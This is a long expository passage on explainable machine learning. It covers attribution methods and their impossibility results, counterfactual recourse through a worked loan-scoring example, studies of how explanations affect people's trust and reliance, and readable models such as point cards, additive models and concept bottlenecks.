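The trick takes deliberate effort, so it does not show that ordinary explanations are false. The combined model also has to discriminate against real applicants to be useful to the lender, so an auditor could catch it without any explanation by comparing the decisions on real men and women, as in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage example. A regulator who looks only at the lender's explanations could miss it.

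### When two methods disagree

Even methods that are not designed to mislead can give different answers. Integrated Gradients starts at a baseline, moves in a straight line to the applicant's file, and adds up the effect of each factor along the way. With a baseline of income 2 and debt 1, it gives the refused applicant +2 for income and −6 for debt, whereas SHAP gave +1.5 and −5.5.

Both pairs add up to −4, the difference between the two scores. They differ because SHAP's calculation also includes someone with an income of 2 and a debt of 3, who has no surplus, while the straight line never passes through such a case. Nothing about the loan network makes one answer more correct than the other. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a similar, earlier example by Sundararajan and Najmi, who also found it unclear which method was right.

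The differences can be much larger in medicine. *qZACH-ViT* compares several maps of one retinal scan, all for the same prediction. Some highlight a narrow strip low in the image, while others cover a much wider area. One scan can't show how often this happens, but a doctor who saw two such maps would not know which to follow. Asking a colleague to outline the diseased area would not help her choose, because the outline would show where the disease is, not which pixels the network used.

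According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the underlying problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well. Running the network more times makes an estimate of a Shapley value more precise, but the estimate can still differ from the Integrated Gradients value. Someone must first decide which question the explanation should answer.

### What the shares leave open

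Many people use feature attribution to predict what would happen if a factor changed. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a wide range of models, the shares it assigns to factors may be no better for this than guessing.

Suppose two lenders score people on income alone, measured in units of 10,000 euros, and both explain a score by comparing it with the score for a baseline income of 2. The first lender's score equals the income. The second lender's score is 2 at an income of 2, rises to 5 at an income of 3, then falls by one point for each further unit. An applicant with an income of 4 scores 4 with both lenders, two points above the baseline score. Because income is the only factor, both lenders tell her that it added two points. But if she earned 10,000 euros more, her score would rise to 5 with the first lender and fall to 3 with the second. She can't tell from the explanation whether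 earning more would raise or lower her score.

The theorem extends this example to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate score for each factor, each factor gets the share it would have had by itself. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Two assumptions about the setting are that the factor can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes she is interested in. The type of model must also be flexible enough to behave in any given way within that range and bend as needed outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this because the functions they compute are made of linear pieces.

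Under these assumptions, for any share and any behaviour near the applicant, some model of that type has both. Consider any rule for deciding from the shares whether a higher income would help. Its sensitivity is the lowest chance, over all models in which income helps, that the rule says so. Its specificity is the lowest chance, over all the others, that it says income does not help. The theorem states that

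specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignored the shares and tossed a coin would have a sensitivity and a specificity of one half each, so no rule can do better than a coin toss.

This result concerns the worst case, and lenders might never train a network as strange as the second lender's. But Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the share has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of a family of one-factor formulas, which are too simple for the theorem to apply. They then tested real networks on five tables of data, including one on credit approvals, and three sets of images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and compared the explanations of 20 cases with what happened when they varied one factor at a time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the neighbourhood of a case, such as gradients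 and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

The experiment on recourse may be a little unfair to SHAP, because it took the size and sign of each share at face value. When the approved customer is the baseline, the refused applicant's income has a share of −1, which at face value suggests that a higher income would hurt her. A reader who knew that the baseline income was higher than hers would correctly conclude that a higher income would help. Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline had the lowest value of every factor, which prevents this confusion, but it was still often close to guessing. The theorem also applies to careful readers, because it allows any rule for interpreting the shares.

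*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions, in which a single group of factors is correlated. It also shows that giving one share to a whole group can avoid that problem. For example, a lender might report one share for all rent-related transactions.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changes that matter. The refused applicant needs the lender to run the network just once, with an income of 5, to learn whether earning 10,000 euros more would help. Checking whether any small change in a factor would make a difference takes more runs. In an example with ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90 per cent of the cases where the model was sensitive to them, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of factors, so this would not work for every combination of 3,000 transactions.

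### When changing one fact changes another

A counterfactual avoids the problem of interpreting shares because the lender has run the network on the altered file. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual as a change to some factors while all the others stay constant. But the applicant has to make that change in her own life, where one factor often affects another.

Suppose the refused applicant sells her delivery van to bring her debt down to 13,300 euros, as the counterfactual suggested. Without the van she gets less work, and her income falls from 40,000 to 30,000 euros. Her score is now (3 − 1.33) − 2 × 0.33 = 1, and the lender refuses her again. Or suppose she borrows 20,000 euros for a course that leads to a job paying 90,000. Her debt is now 50,000 euros, so her score is (9 − 5) − 2 × (5 − 1) = −4, which is lower than before.

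The link can also work in her favour. If she finds a job that pays 60,000 euros and uses 10,000 of the extra money to reduce her debt, her score is (6 − 2) − 2 × (2 − 1) = 2, and she gets the loan. According to the counterfactual about income alone, she would have had to earn 90,000.

The gap is wider in medicine. Wachter and colleagues also built a network that predicted the risk of diabetes from eight factors, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. For one woman, the counterfactual was a particular level of insulin in her blood. No treatment would change her insulin without changing anything else in her body. A counterfactual about her age would give her no recourse, because she can't change her age.

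To recommend actions reliably, a lender would need a causal model of how each action affects every factor in the file. Wachter and colleagues know that their method lacks one, but they think such models are very hard to build and to explain to the public. For the loan network, there may be an easier solution. The applicant usually knows more than the lender about how she would pay off her debt, so she could supply the causal knowledge herself by entering the income and debt she expects to have, and the lender could tell her the result. This would be much less practical with a network that uses every transaction, because she can hardly predict a year of transactions.

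### What partial explanations are good for

Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a completely faithful explanation of a model would often have to be a complete description of it, which would not help anyone who could not follow the model itself. On this view, an explanation can leave things out as long as it is accurate about what the person wants to know. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a similar, pragmatic position, on which an explanation is a simpler model of a system, and whoever produces it should state which questions it can answer and how often its answers are wrong.

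Many of the failures above come from using a method that doesn't suit the question. A share of −6 for debt is a good answer if the applicant asks why she scored lower than a particular customer who got the loan, but it is misleading if she reads it as advice. A developer can use LIME to find that a program relies on the word "Posting", even if LIME's figures for each word are only approximate, because the developer only needs to know that something is wrong.

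The defence works particularly well for counterfactuals when someone wants to check her file. An applicant who owes 10,000 euros, and learns that she would have got the loan with a debt of 13,300, knows at once that her file contains an error. Wachter and colleagues argue that treating factors as independent is sensible for this purpose, because a clerk's mistake about her debt does not change her income.

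Gilpin and colleagues hold that an explanation must be both understandable and true to the model. They argue that most existing methods serve developers and don't tell the public why a decision happened. Counterfactuals partly meet this standard, since anyone with access to the network can check one by running the network once. LIME's figures are harder to trust because they come from a second model that may not match the network.

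Even a counterfactual that has passed this check explains only the decision about one applicant. Wachter and colleagues think large statistical comparisons are probably better than any explanation of individual decisions for detecting whether a model treats groups unfairly.

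## What explanations do to the people who receive them

A lender can check a counterfactual by running its network once more, but finding out how the explanation affects the applicant requires an experiment on people. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant, who earns 40,000 euros and owes 30,000, that her debt is too high for her income. She may feel that she understands the decision. A researcher could test her understanding by asking whether she would get the loan after paying off 10,000 euros. She might well say yes, but her score would be (4 − 2) − 2 × (2 − 1) = 0, and the lender would refuse her again.

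Some studies measure whether people feel they understand a system, but not whether they actually do. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) used a language model to explain in words the charts that explanation programs produce. With these explanations, people rated their understanding of the AI and their trust in it higher. Almost all of the rise in trust (0.239 out of 0.255) was associated with the rise in felt understanding, so people seem to trust a system more when they feel they understand it. But both measures were people's own ratings, and a fluent, false explanation might have had the same effect.

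### Telling trust from warranted trust

Well-judged trust means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. To measure this, researchers need to know what a person would have decided alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) compares each person's first decision, the AI's advice and the person's final decision. People over-rely on the AI when they give up a correct decision for wrong advice, and rely too much on themselves when they keep a wrong decision despite correct advice.

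Imagine an experiment in which loan officers judge 200 files, see the network's recommendation for each, and then decide again. In 100 of the files the officer was wrong at first and the network was right, and in the other 100 it was the other way round. Half the officers also see explanations. The results might look like this:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Officer rightly switches to the network's answer | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
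| Officer wrongly switches to the network's answer | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Final decisions that are correct | 130 of 200 | 130 of 200 |

With explanations, the officers switch 110 times instead of 70, so they trust the network more, but they get no more decisions right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, warns that counting agreements or switches does not show whether people were right to rely on the AI.

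The choice of cases matters just as much. If the imaginary experiment had included only files that the network got right, explanations would have seemed to raise accuracy from 50 to 70 per cent. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a favourable result of this kind. The researchers acknowledge that they used only cases where the diagnostic advice was correct, and that wrong advice could impair people's performance. Their result shows that explanations can help people accept good advice, but not whether the same explanations would also have led them to accept bad advice.

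An experiment also has to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction that comes with it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does this by revealing the two in stages. Another check is to give people deliberately wrong explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers who built a program for setting insulin doses shuffled the factors and their contributions in ten cases without telling the doctors. If doctors benefit as much from shuffled explanations as from real ones, they can't be learning anything from the content.

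### An unfavourable court decision

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had decided against them with help from AI. Some participants received an explanation of how the AI worked, others of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received none. The only figures come from a UCD Smurfit School press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*.

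On a seven-point scale, confidence in the reliability of the process was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust was 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one. The intention to appeal was 5.26 among people who got no explanation, 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it reached its recommendation. These are large differences for a short text, although people who got explanations still leaned slightly towards appealing.

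The release presents this as good news for courts. Whether it is good for the people concerned depends on who gives up their appeal. Suppose 100 people lose their cases and 20 of the decisions are wrong. Without explanations, 60 people appeal, including 12 of the 20 who received wrong decisions. With explanations, 40 appeal. If the explanations deter only people whose cases the court decided correctly, 20 people avoid a hopeless appeal and the court has more time for the others. If they deter everyone equally, only 8 of the 20 appeal, and four more wrong decisions go unchallenged.

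The average intention to appeal would fall in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to give some participants a decision with a mistake they could discover, and test whether the explanation made those participants more likely to appeal. The release describes no such comparison, so the study as described cannot show whether the effect is good.

Respect was the strongest influence on trust in this study. The researchers attribute 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust to people's sense that the court respected them. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that explanations signal that the court respects people's need to understand. That signal has some value even to someone who rightly loses. But an inaccurate explanation can also signal respect, and it might calm people without helping them.

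The participants in the Dublin study all imagined an unfavourable outcome. Pfeuffer, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt, and her colleagues varied both the outcome and the amount of information in an online experiment with 929 people, who considered four situations in which an AI system allocated resources. Whether the outcome was favourable predicted their ratings of fairness, trust and acceptance better than any other single factor. If ratings depend this much on the outcome, they are a poor measure of whether an explanation was adequate.

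### Doctors and a biased model

When a network reads a patient's scan, the patient depends on her doctor to catch the network's mistakes. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help doctors do this in a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes the study for the university.

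The team gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to decide whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, and got about 73 per cent right without help. They then saw an AI model's rating for each disease. A randomly chosen half also saw a saliency map, or heatmap, of the chest X-ray.

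A reasonably accurate model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The team had also trained some models to be biased. One, for example, rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not help clinicians recover from this. Some heatmaps highlighted low bone density, which is a sign of age and not of pneumonia.

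The heatmaps gave the clinicians an area to examine, but this didn't protect them from the biased models. Jabbour says this is because a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A highlighted patch of bone shows which area influenced the model, but the clinician has to infer that the model was estimating the patient's age. A sentence such as "this rating is based mainly on the patient's age" might have worked much better, so the result counts against heatmaps more than against explanations in general.

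Other studies of doctors have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 studies that measured whether explanations improved the performance of clinicians who used AI. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Ten studies looked at trust and related attitudes, which rose in four, fell in three and did not change in three. Some of the falls were welcome because the explanations had made clinicians more suspicious of wrong advice.

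*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* is more favourable. It reports that clinicians with explainable tools often do better than either clinicians or opaque models alone, and that they miss fewer lesions. But neither comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, because clinicians who see only the network's prediction may also do better than both. The review also warns that a persuasive but wrong image can make clinicians overconfident.

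An experiment with 35 neurosurgeons compared AI predictions with and without an explanation. The neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a prediction, then with the prediction and a saliency map. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when the map was added. The gain from adding the map was about seven readings out of 875, which could easily be due to chance. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent), including this one, as having a low risk of bias.

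Clinicians may value explanations that don't improve their decisions. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, clinicians rated an AI's advice on treating sepsis as more useful, and felt more confident in it, when it came with an explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated how far pregnancies had progressed, first alone, then with a model's prediction, then with an explanation as well. The prediction reduced their errors, but adding the explanation did not significantly change how much they trusted or relied on the model.

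Their confidence rose anyway. Those who found the explanations helpful became more confident about some cases and less about others, which suggests they were using the explanations to judge when to be sure. The rest may have grown more confident simply because they were doing the task for the third time. When an experiment always shows the explanation last, researchers can mistake the effect of practice for understanding. A control group that sees the same prediction twice, with no explanation, would help separate the two.

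### When people can see the formula

The heatmaps and many of the other explanations in these studies came from after-the-fact methods, which can misrepresent how the network works. An accurate view of a model's own calculation might work better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public.

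In one experiment, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two factors (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. All four versions made the same predictions on ordinary apartments, so any difference in the participants' behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

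Participants guessed each prediction before it appeared, which tested how well they understood the model. People who saw the two-factor formula guessed best, while those who saw the eight-factor formula did worse than people who saw no formula. In the first experiment, people were 0.25 points more confident, on a five-point scale, in the visible two-factor model than in the hidden eight-factor one, but they followed its predictions no more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. On ordinary apartments, participants would on average have done better by copying the model than by adjusting its predictions.

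The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw the formula had the information they needed to understand the error, yet they corrected the price less than people who didn't see it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula took up too much of people's attention. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

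A loan officer who can see the formula could make the same kind of mistake. He might work through the surplus and the excess debt correctly but not notice that a student's file lists a debt of 300,000 euros. The experiments suggest two simple precautions that the lender could take without hiding the formula. It could ask him for his own view before he sees the score, and it could flag unusual files.

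### When the AI gives reasons for a wrong answer

Explanations in words may be easier to read than heatmaps or formulas, but they can also be more persuasive. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports experiments in which people checked facts with different kinds of AI help. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its judgement, evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than people with no help. In these cases, someone who would have been right 50 per cent of the time without help would have been right about 32 per cent of the time with it. Also showing the AI's confidence hardly changed this.

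People who saw only the AI's judgement, or only supporting material without a judgement, also did somewhat worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The analysis didn't directly test how much harm the reasoning added. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about letting a language model write the explanation for a loan officer, because a model can generate a fluent argument for a mistaken refusal. Giving the officer the applicant's bank records without a recommendation may be safer, at least for a first look.

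*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, reports that explanations may increase trust in AI in some contexts but not in all. The studies range from data governance to user-interface design, so an average over them would be a poor guide to how applicants respond to one lender's letter. Another review, summarised in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, found that clear, concise and medically relevant explanations can increase clinicians' trust, while confusing ones can leave it unchanged or reduce it. Trust can therefore partly indicate whether an explanation is readable, but not whether it is true.

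### Whether explanations serve their purposes

An affected person needs an explanation to plan, to get a better decision, to find mistakes, to judge the reasons and to hold the lender to them. The experiments provide much more evidence about some of these purposes than about others.

The apartment experiments support giving people a short rule to plan with. Participants learned to predict a two-factor model much better than an eight-factor one, even though both formulas were visible. This fits Vredenburgh's proposal that lenders explain complex models through simpler rules, but the short rule in the experiment was the model's actual rule, whereas a simplified one could mislead people.

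In one randomised comparison relevant to recourse, 118 participants each saw a counterfactual image, a LIME explanation, or a map from a method that traces the output back through the network. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that counterfactuals did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants weren't medical experts, which limits the value of the result for doctors but makes it more relevant to loan applicants. But they didn't have to act on what they learned, so the experiment can't show whether counterfactuals help people get a different decision.

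The evidence on finding mistakes is discouraging, but it mostly concerns mistakes in a model's reasoning. The clinicians had to realise that bone density was irrelevant, and the apartment buyers had to notice that the formula ignored bedrooms. An applicant can much more easily spot a wrong debt in her file, because she knows what she owes. People affected by a decision may therefore be better at checking facts about themselves than these experiments suggest. There is less reason to expect them to spot a bad rule, such as one that counts grocery shopping on Thursdays against them.

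Higher trust can even be the wrong result when the purpose of an explanation is to hold a decision-maker to account. The explanation the Finnish loan applicant received presumably made him trust the lender less, and it gave him a reason to complain. It would have looked like a failure in a study that scored explanations by trust or by acceptance of the outcome.

### From imagined refusals to real ones

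The Dublin participants had lost nothing, and they could say they would appeal without having to do it. A real appeal takes time and often money, so an intention of 4.33 on a seven-point scale may correspond to very few actual appeals. People who have actually lost something also know things that nobody in an imagined case can know, such as whether a document in the file is out of date. They might read an explanation more carefully because they need the money, or they might be too upset to read it at all, and an imagined case can't show which.

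The samples matter too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and accepted only those with approval ratings above 97 per cent on earlier work. These workers are used to reading instructions closely, so they may be better at following a formula than many credit applicants. They may also have less reason to look for a way around it.

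In studies that use written cases, professionals can't examine the patient, and their mistakes hurt nobody. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* came closer to real conditions by putting physicians in a simulated intensive care room with a mannequin as the patient. An experimenter playing the nurse asked them to prescribe treatment for the next hour. The physicians received both safe and unsafe AI recommendations for six patients with sepsis. The simulation still lasted only one session, while a loan officer may use the same model for years. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that researchers have rarely studied how people's reliance on AI develops over time.

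A lender could compare two kinds of explanation by randomly sending some refused applicants a list of the main reasons and others a set of changes that would have got them the loan, provided that both letters met the legal requirements. It could then count how many people in each group corrected their files, appealed successfully or got a loan later. Independent reviewers would also have to check a sample of the people who did nothing, because those who were wrongly refused would otherwise appear satisfied.

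## Building models that can be read directly

A lender that wants to give applicants true explanations could replace its network with a model that people can follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that it should. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. An after-the-fact explanation that matched a model everywhere would be an equivalent model, and the lender could use it instead. Any other explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases.
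2. If the data consist of meaningful factors, such as income and debt, readable models often predict about as well as opaque ones.
3. In high-stakes decisions, a flawed or overcomplicated model costs more than the extra work of building a readable one.
4. So high-stakes decisions should use readable models.

### Whether explanations must be wrong

The first step is right about explanations that stand in for a whole model. If a simple model agrees with the lender's network on 90 per cent of applicants, it misdescribes the network for the other 10 per cent, and Rudin argues that nobody can trust such an explanation without knowing when it is correct. The lender could find the disagreements by running both models on every file, but even where the models reach the same decision, they may do so for different reasons.

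Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler model to its scores. Because their model used race, they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

But an explanation can be partial and still be true. The refused applicant, who earns 40,000 euros and owes 30,000, would have got the loan with a debt of 13,300. That is true of the network, though it leaves out nearly everything else about it. Rudin separately objects that partial explanations often tell people too little. In one of her examples, a saliency map shows which parts of a dog photograph count as evidence for "Siberian husky", but the map of evidence for "transverse flute" in that photograph looks essentially the same.

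### Points, curves and named concepts

The simplest readable models are point-scoring rules. The lender could use this card and approve anyone with 2 points or more:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Income of at least 30,000 euros | +1 |
| Income of at least 60,000 euros | +1 |
| Debt of 10,000 euros or less | +2 |
| Debt above 20,000 euros | −2 |

The refused applicant scores 1 − 2 = −1. With a debt of 10,000 euros, she would score 3 and get the loan. The card is cruder than the network. It adds no points for income beyond 60,000 euros, so someone who earns 90,000 and owes 30,000 scores 0, although the network would approve her.

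Doctors have written hundreds of such cards by hand. RiskSLIM, a program that Rudin helped to develop, produces them from data. It looks for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that minimise

average prediction error + λ × number of facts with non-zero points

where λ is the increase in error that the lender would accept to make the card one line shorter. With only ten possible facts there are 21¹⁰ cards, or about 17 trillion, so the program has to rule out most of them without trying them. One of its cards predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for the arrests and one for his age. The card puts his risk at 73.1 per cent.

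An additive model replaces the steps with curves. It gives each input factor a curve of its own, reads off the height of each curve for the applicant, and adds the heights:

score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(debt)

The loan network can almost be written this way. Let f₁ be the income itself, let f₂ be −debt − 2 × ReLU(debt − 1), and set the constant to 0. The income curve is a straight line, and the debt curve gets steeper once the debt passes 10,000 euros. The refused applicant gets 4 − 7 = −3, as before. The two models' scores differ only for people who owe more than they earn, all of whom are refused under both models. The lender could therefore replace the network with the two curves without changing any decision.

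If the effect of one factor depends on another, developers can add a term for the pair and display it as a coloured map. But Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the maps common additive methods produce are often too irregular to interpret or to check against expert knowledge. He restricts each map to a single smooth hill or dip. On six datasets, the restricted models were about as accurate as standard additive models without pairs, and nearly as accurate as those with pairs.

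Points and curves need named factors, which a photograph or a list of 3,000 transactions does not provide. A concept bottleneck model uses a neural network to supply them by estimating whether certain named concepts apply. A second model then makes the decision from those estimates alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks.

Suppose the first stage reads an applicant's transactions and estimates a probability of 0.2 that she has regular wages, 0.9 that she pays her rent on time and 0.7 that she gambles. The second stage computes

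3 × wages + 2 × rent − 2 × gambling = 0.6 + 1.8 − 1.4 = 1

and the lender refuses her because she needs 2. She then brings payslips that prove she has regular wages. The lender changes 0.2 to 1, the score rises to 3.4, and she gets the loan. She still doesn't know why the first stage missed her wages, because that stage is as opaque as any other network. But the mistake was about a fact that she could recognise and correct.

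This works only if the concepts mean what their names suggest. Developers can train the two stages separately or together, as *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes. If the stages are trained together, the first might learn to raise the "gambling" figure for customers from poor districts, whether or not they gamble, because this helps predict defaults. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) uses corrections to test for this kind of problem. If information bypasses the bottleneck, changing the concepts should affect the model's predictions less.

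Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that choosing carefully which concepts to correct could reduce errors more than ten times as much as the existing method, for the same number of corrections. They also found pitfalls that raise concerns about reliability and fairness. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), one program describes an image in words and a second classifies the description. Adding one suitable concept to the description raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes that the program most often got wrong. However, the researchers took the concept from the correct class, which a loan officer correcting a file would not know.

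### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the study, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Another program, which learned readable rules from the same kind of data, produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

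Caruana had trained the neural network. According to his talk abstract for AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team asked the doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. The doctors said it was probably a true pattern. They considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia patients that those with both conditions usually went straight to intensive care. The treatment there worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. According to Caruana's slides from a 2017 talk, people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

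The data recorded how patients with asthma fared after intensive treatment, but the hospital needed to know how they would fare without it. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home and removed the care that had made their risk look low. In slides from 2022, Caruana notes that a health insurer could use the model as it is, because an insurer wants to know what will happen under existing care.

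The team assumed that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected that, for example by removing asthma from the data and retraining the network, but they were more worried about patterns they didn't know about. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received especially intensive treatment, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home. The team chose logistic regression, a readable weighted sum, for use on patients. The regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could correct this by changing the sign of one weight.

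About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the study and tested it on another 4,352. The model had 46 curves, one for each factor, and ten maps for pairs of factors. Asthma again seemed to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. A doctor can delete or redraw such a curve, but she cannot use the data to decide how high the asthma curve should be, because they include few patients with asthma who went without intensive treatment.

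Accuracy figures would not have exposed the problem, since the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. An after-the-fact method might have exposed it. Someone could have changed "asthma" from no to yes in a few hundred patients' files, run the network again and seen the predicted risk fall. Testing all 46 factors this way would also have been practical. With the readable models, nobody needed to suspect asthma first, but doctors still had to recognize what was wrong with the rule.

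### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Caruana and colleagues found no measurable loss of accuracy from using the additive model on the pneumonia data. They compared models by the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived. This chance was 0.857 for the additive model with pairs, 0.849 and 0.846 for two large collections of decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression. The 1990s neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so it was about as accurate as the additive model.

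Rudin describes a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO required entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Readable models predicted just as well, and an additive model that Rudin had worked on won a prize. She also reports that a list of three rules predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. This comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin says it would be readable if its owner published it.

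Broader comparisons mostly support her claim about tables of named factors. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, cite a study by Kruschel and colleagues in which seven kinds of additive model were competitive with five opaque methods on 20 datasets. They also tested their own additive model on 300 datasets, where it ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods. For 40 of these datasets, they left a whole region of cases out of the training data, as if a lender had never seen applicants with a certain mix of income and debt. Their model lost less accuracy on the missing region than LightGBM, a leading method based on decision trees.

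That model is readable only in a loose sense. It can use a map for every pair of factors, so with 30 factors it would have 30 curves and up to 435 maps. A version without pairs was less accurate, so some of the model's accuracy came from the maps, which are the hardest part to read. People struggled with even a visible formula of eight factors in the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

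Opaque models still get the best results. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 methods on 51 carefully chosen datasets and got the best results by combining many models of different kinds, which no one could follow as a whole. Their ranking is based on how often one method beats another, not by how much, so a method can rank well below the leaders and still be almost as accurate. Whether the small difference matters depends on the lender. Nubank, for example, decided that a 1.25 per cent improvement in ranking its customers justified a network with 330 million weights.

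The gap should be widest where many factors interact. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on such data but remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets. A lender also can't easily look up which readable model to use. Billa et al. compared readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default. Methods that search for especially short models took much longer to train.

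Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, disagree with Rudin. They agree that a readable model is preferable when it is equally accurate, but they consider restricting the choice to readable models "often a severe limitation". Their view is more convincing for images and text. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a curve for each pixel would be useless.

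Rudin thinks that even image networks can be partly readable. She describes one that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the network it was built from. A person can see which parts the network matched but may not know whether it matched two throats by colour or by shape, because the network learned its own measure of similarity.

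### Why a simple model might be among the good ones

Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate, readable models in many fields. When data are limited, many models usually fit them almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably includes a model simple enough to read.

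Suppose the lender tests its network and a points card on 1,000 past borrowers. The network classifies 900 correctly and the card 895. They disagree on 45 people, of whom the network gets 25 right and the card 20. A difference of five among 45 disagreements could easily be due to chance, so the lender has no good evidence that the network is more accurate and might as well use the card.

With a million borrowers and the same proportions, the network would classify 5,000 more people correctly than the card, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Part of the argument therefore depends on the data being limited. Nubank, which trained its model on 203 million records, can detect much smaller differences than a local lender can.

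A large set of good models may also contain no simple ones. Retraining a network from different random weights produces another network that is about as accurate, and a lender could do this thousands of times and still have only networks. If the real pattern in the data had hundreds of irregular bends, every accurate model would have to reproduce them. Rudin says only that a varied set "probably" contains simpler models and that they may be hard to find, so a lender has good reason to look for a readable model but no guarantee of finding one.

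The decision for each of the 45 people depends on which model the lender picks, and the lender can't choose on accuracy because the models predict equally well. If one of these applicants asks why the lender used the model that refused her, the lender can't truthfully say that it predicts best. A better answer would be that it predicts as well as the others and that she can check it.

### Whether high-stakes decisions should use them

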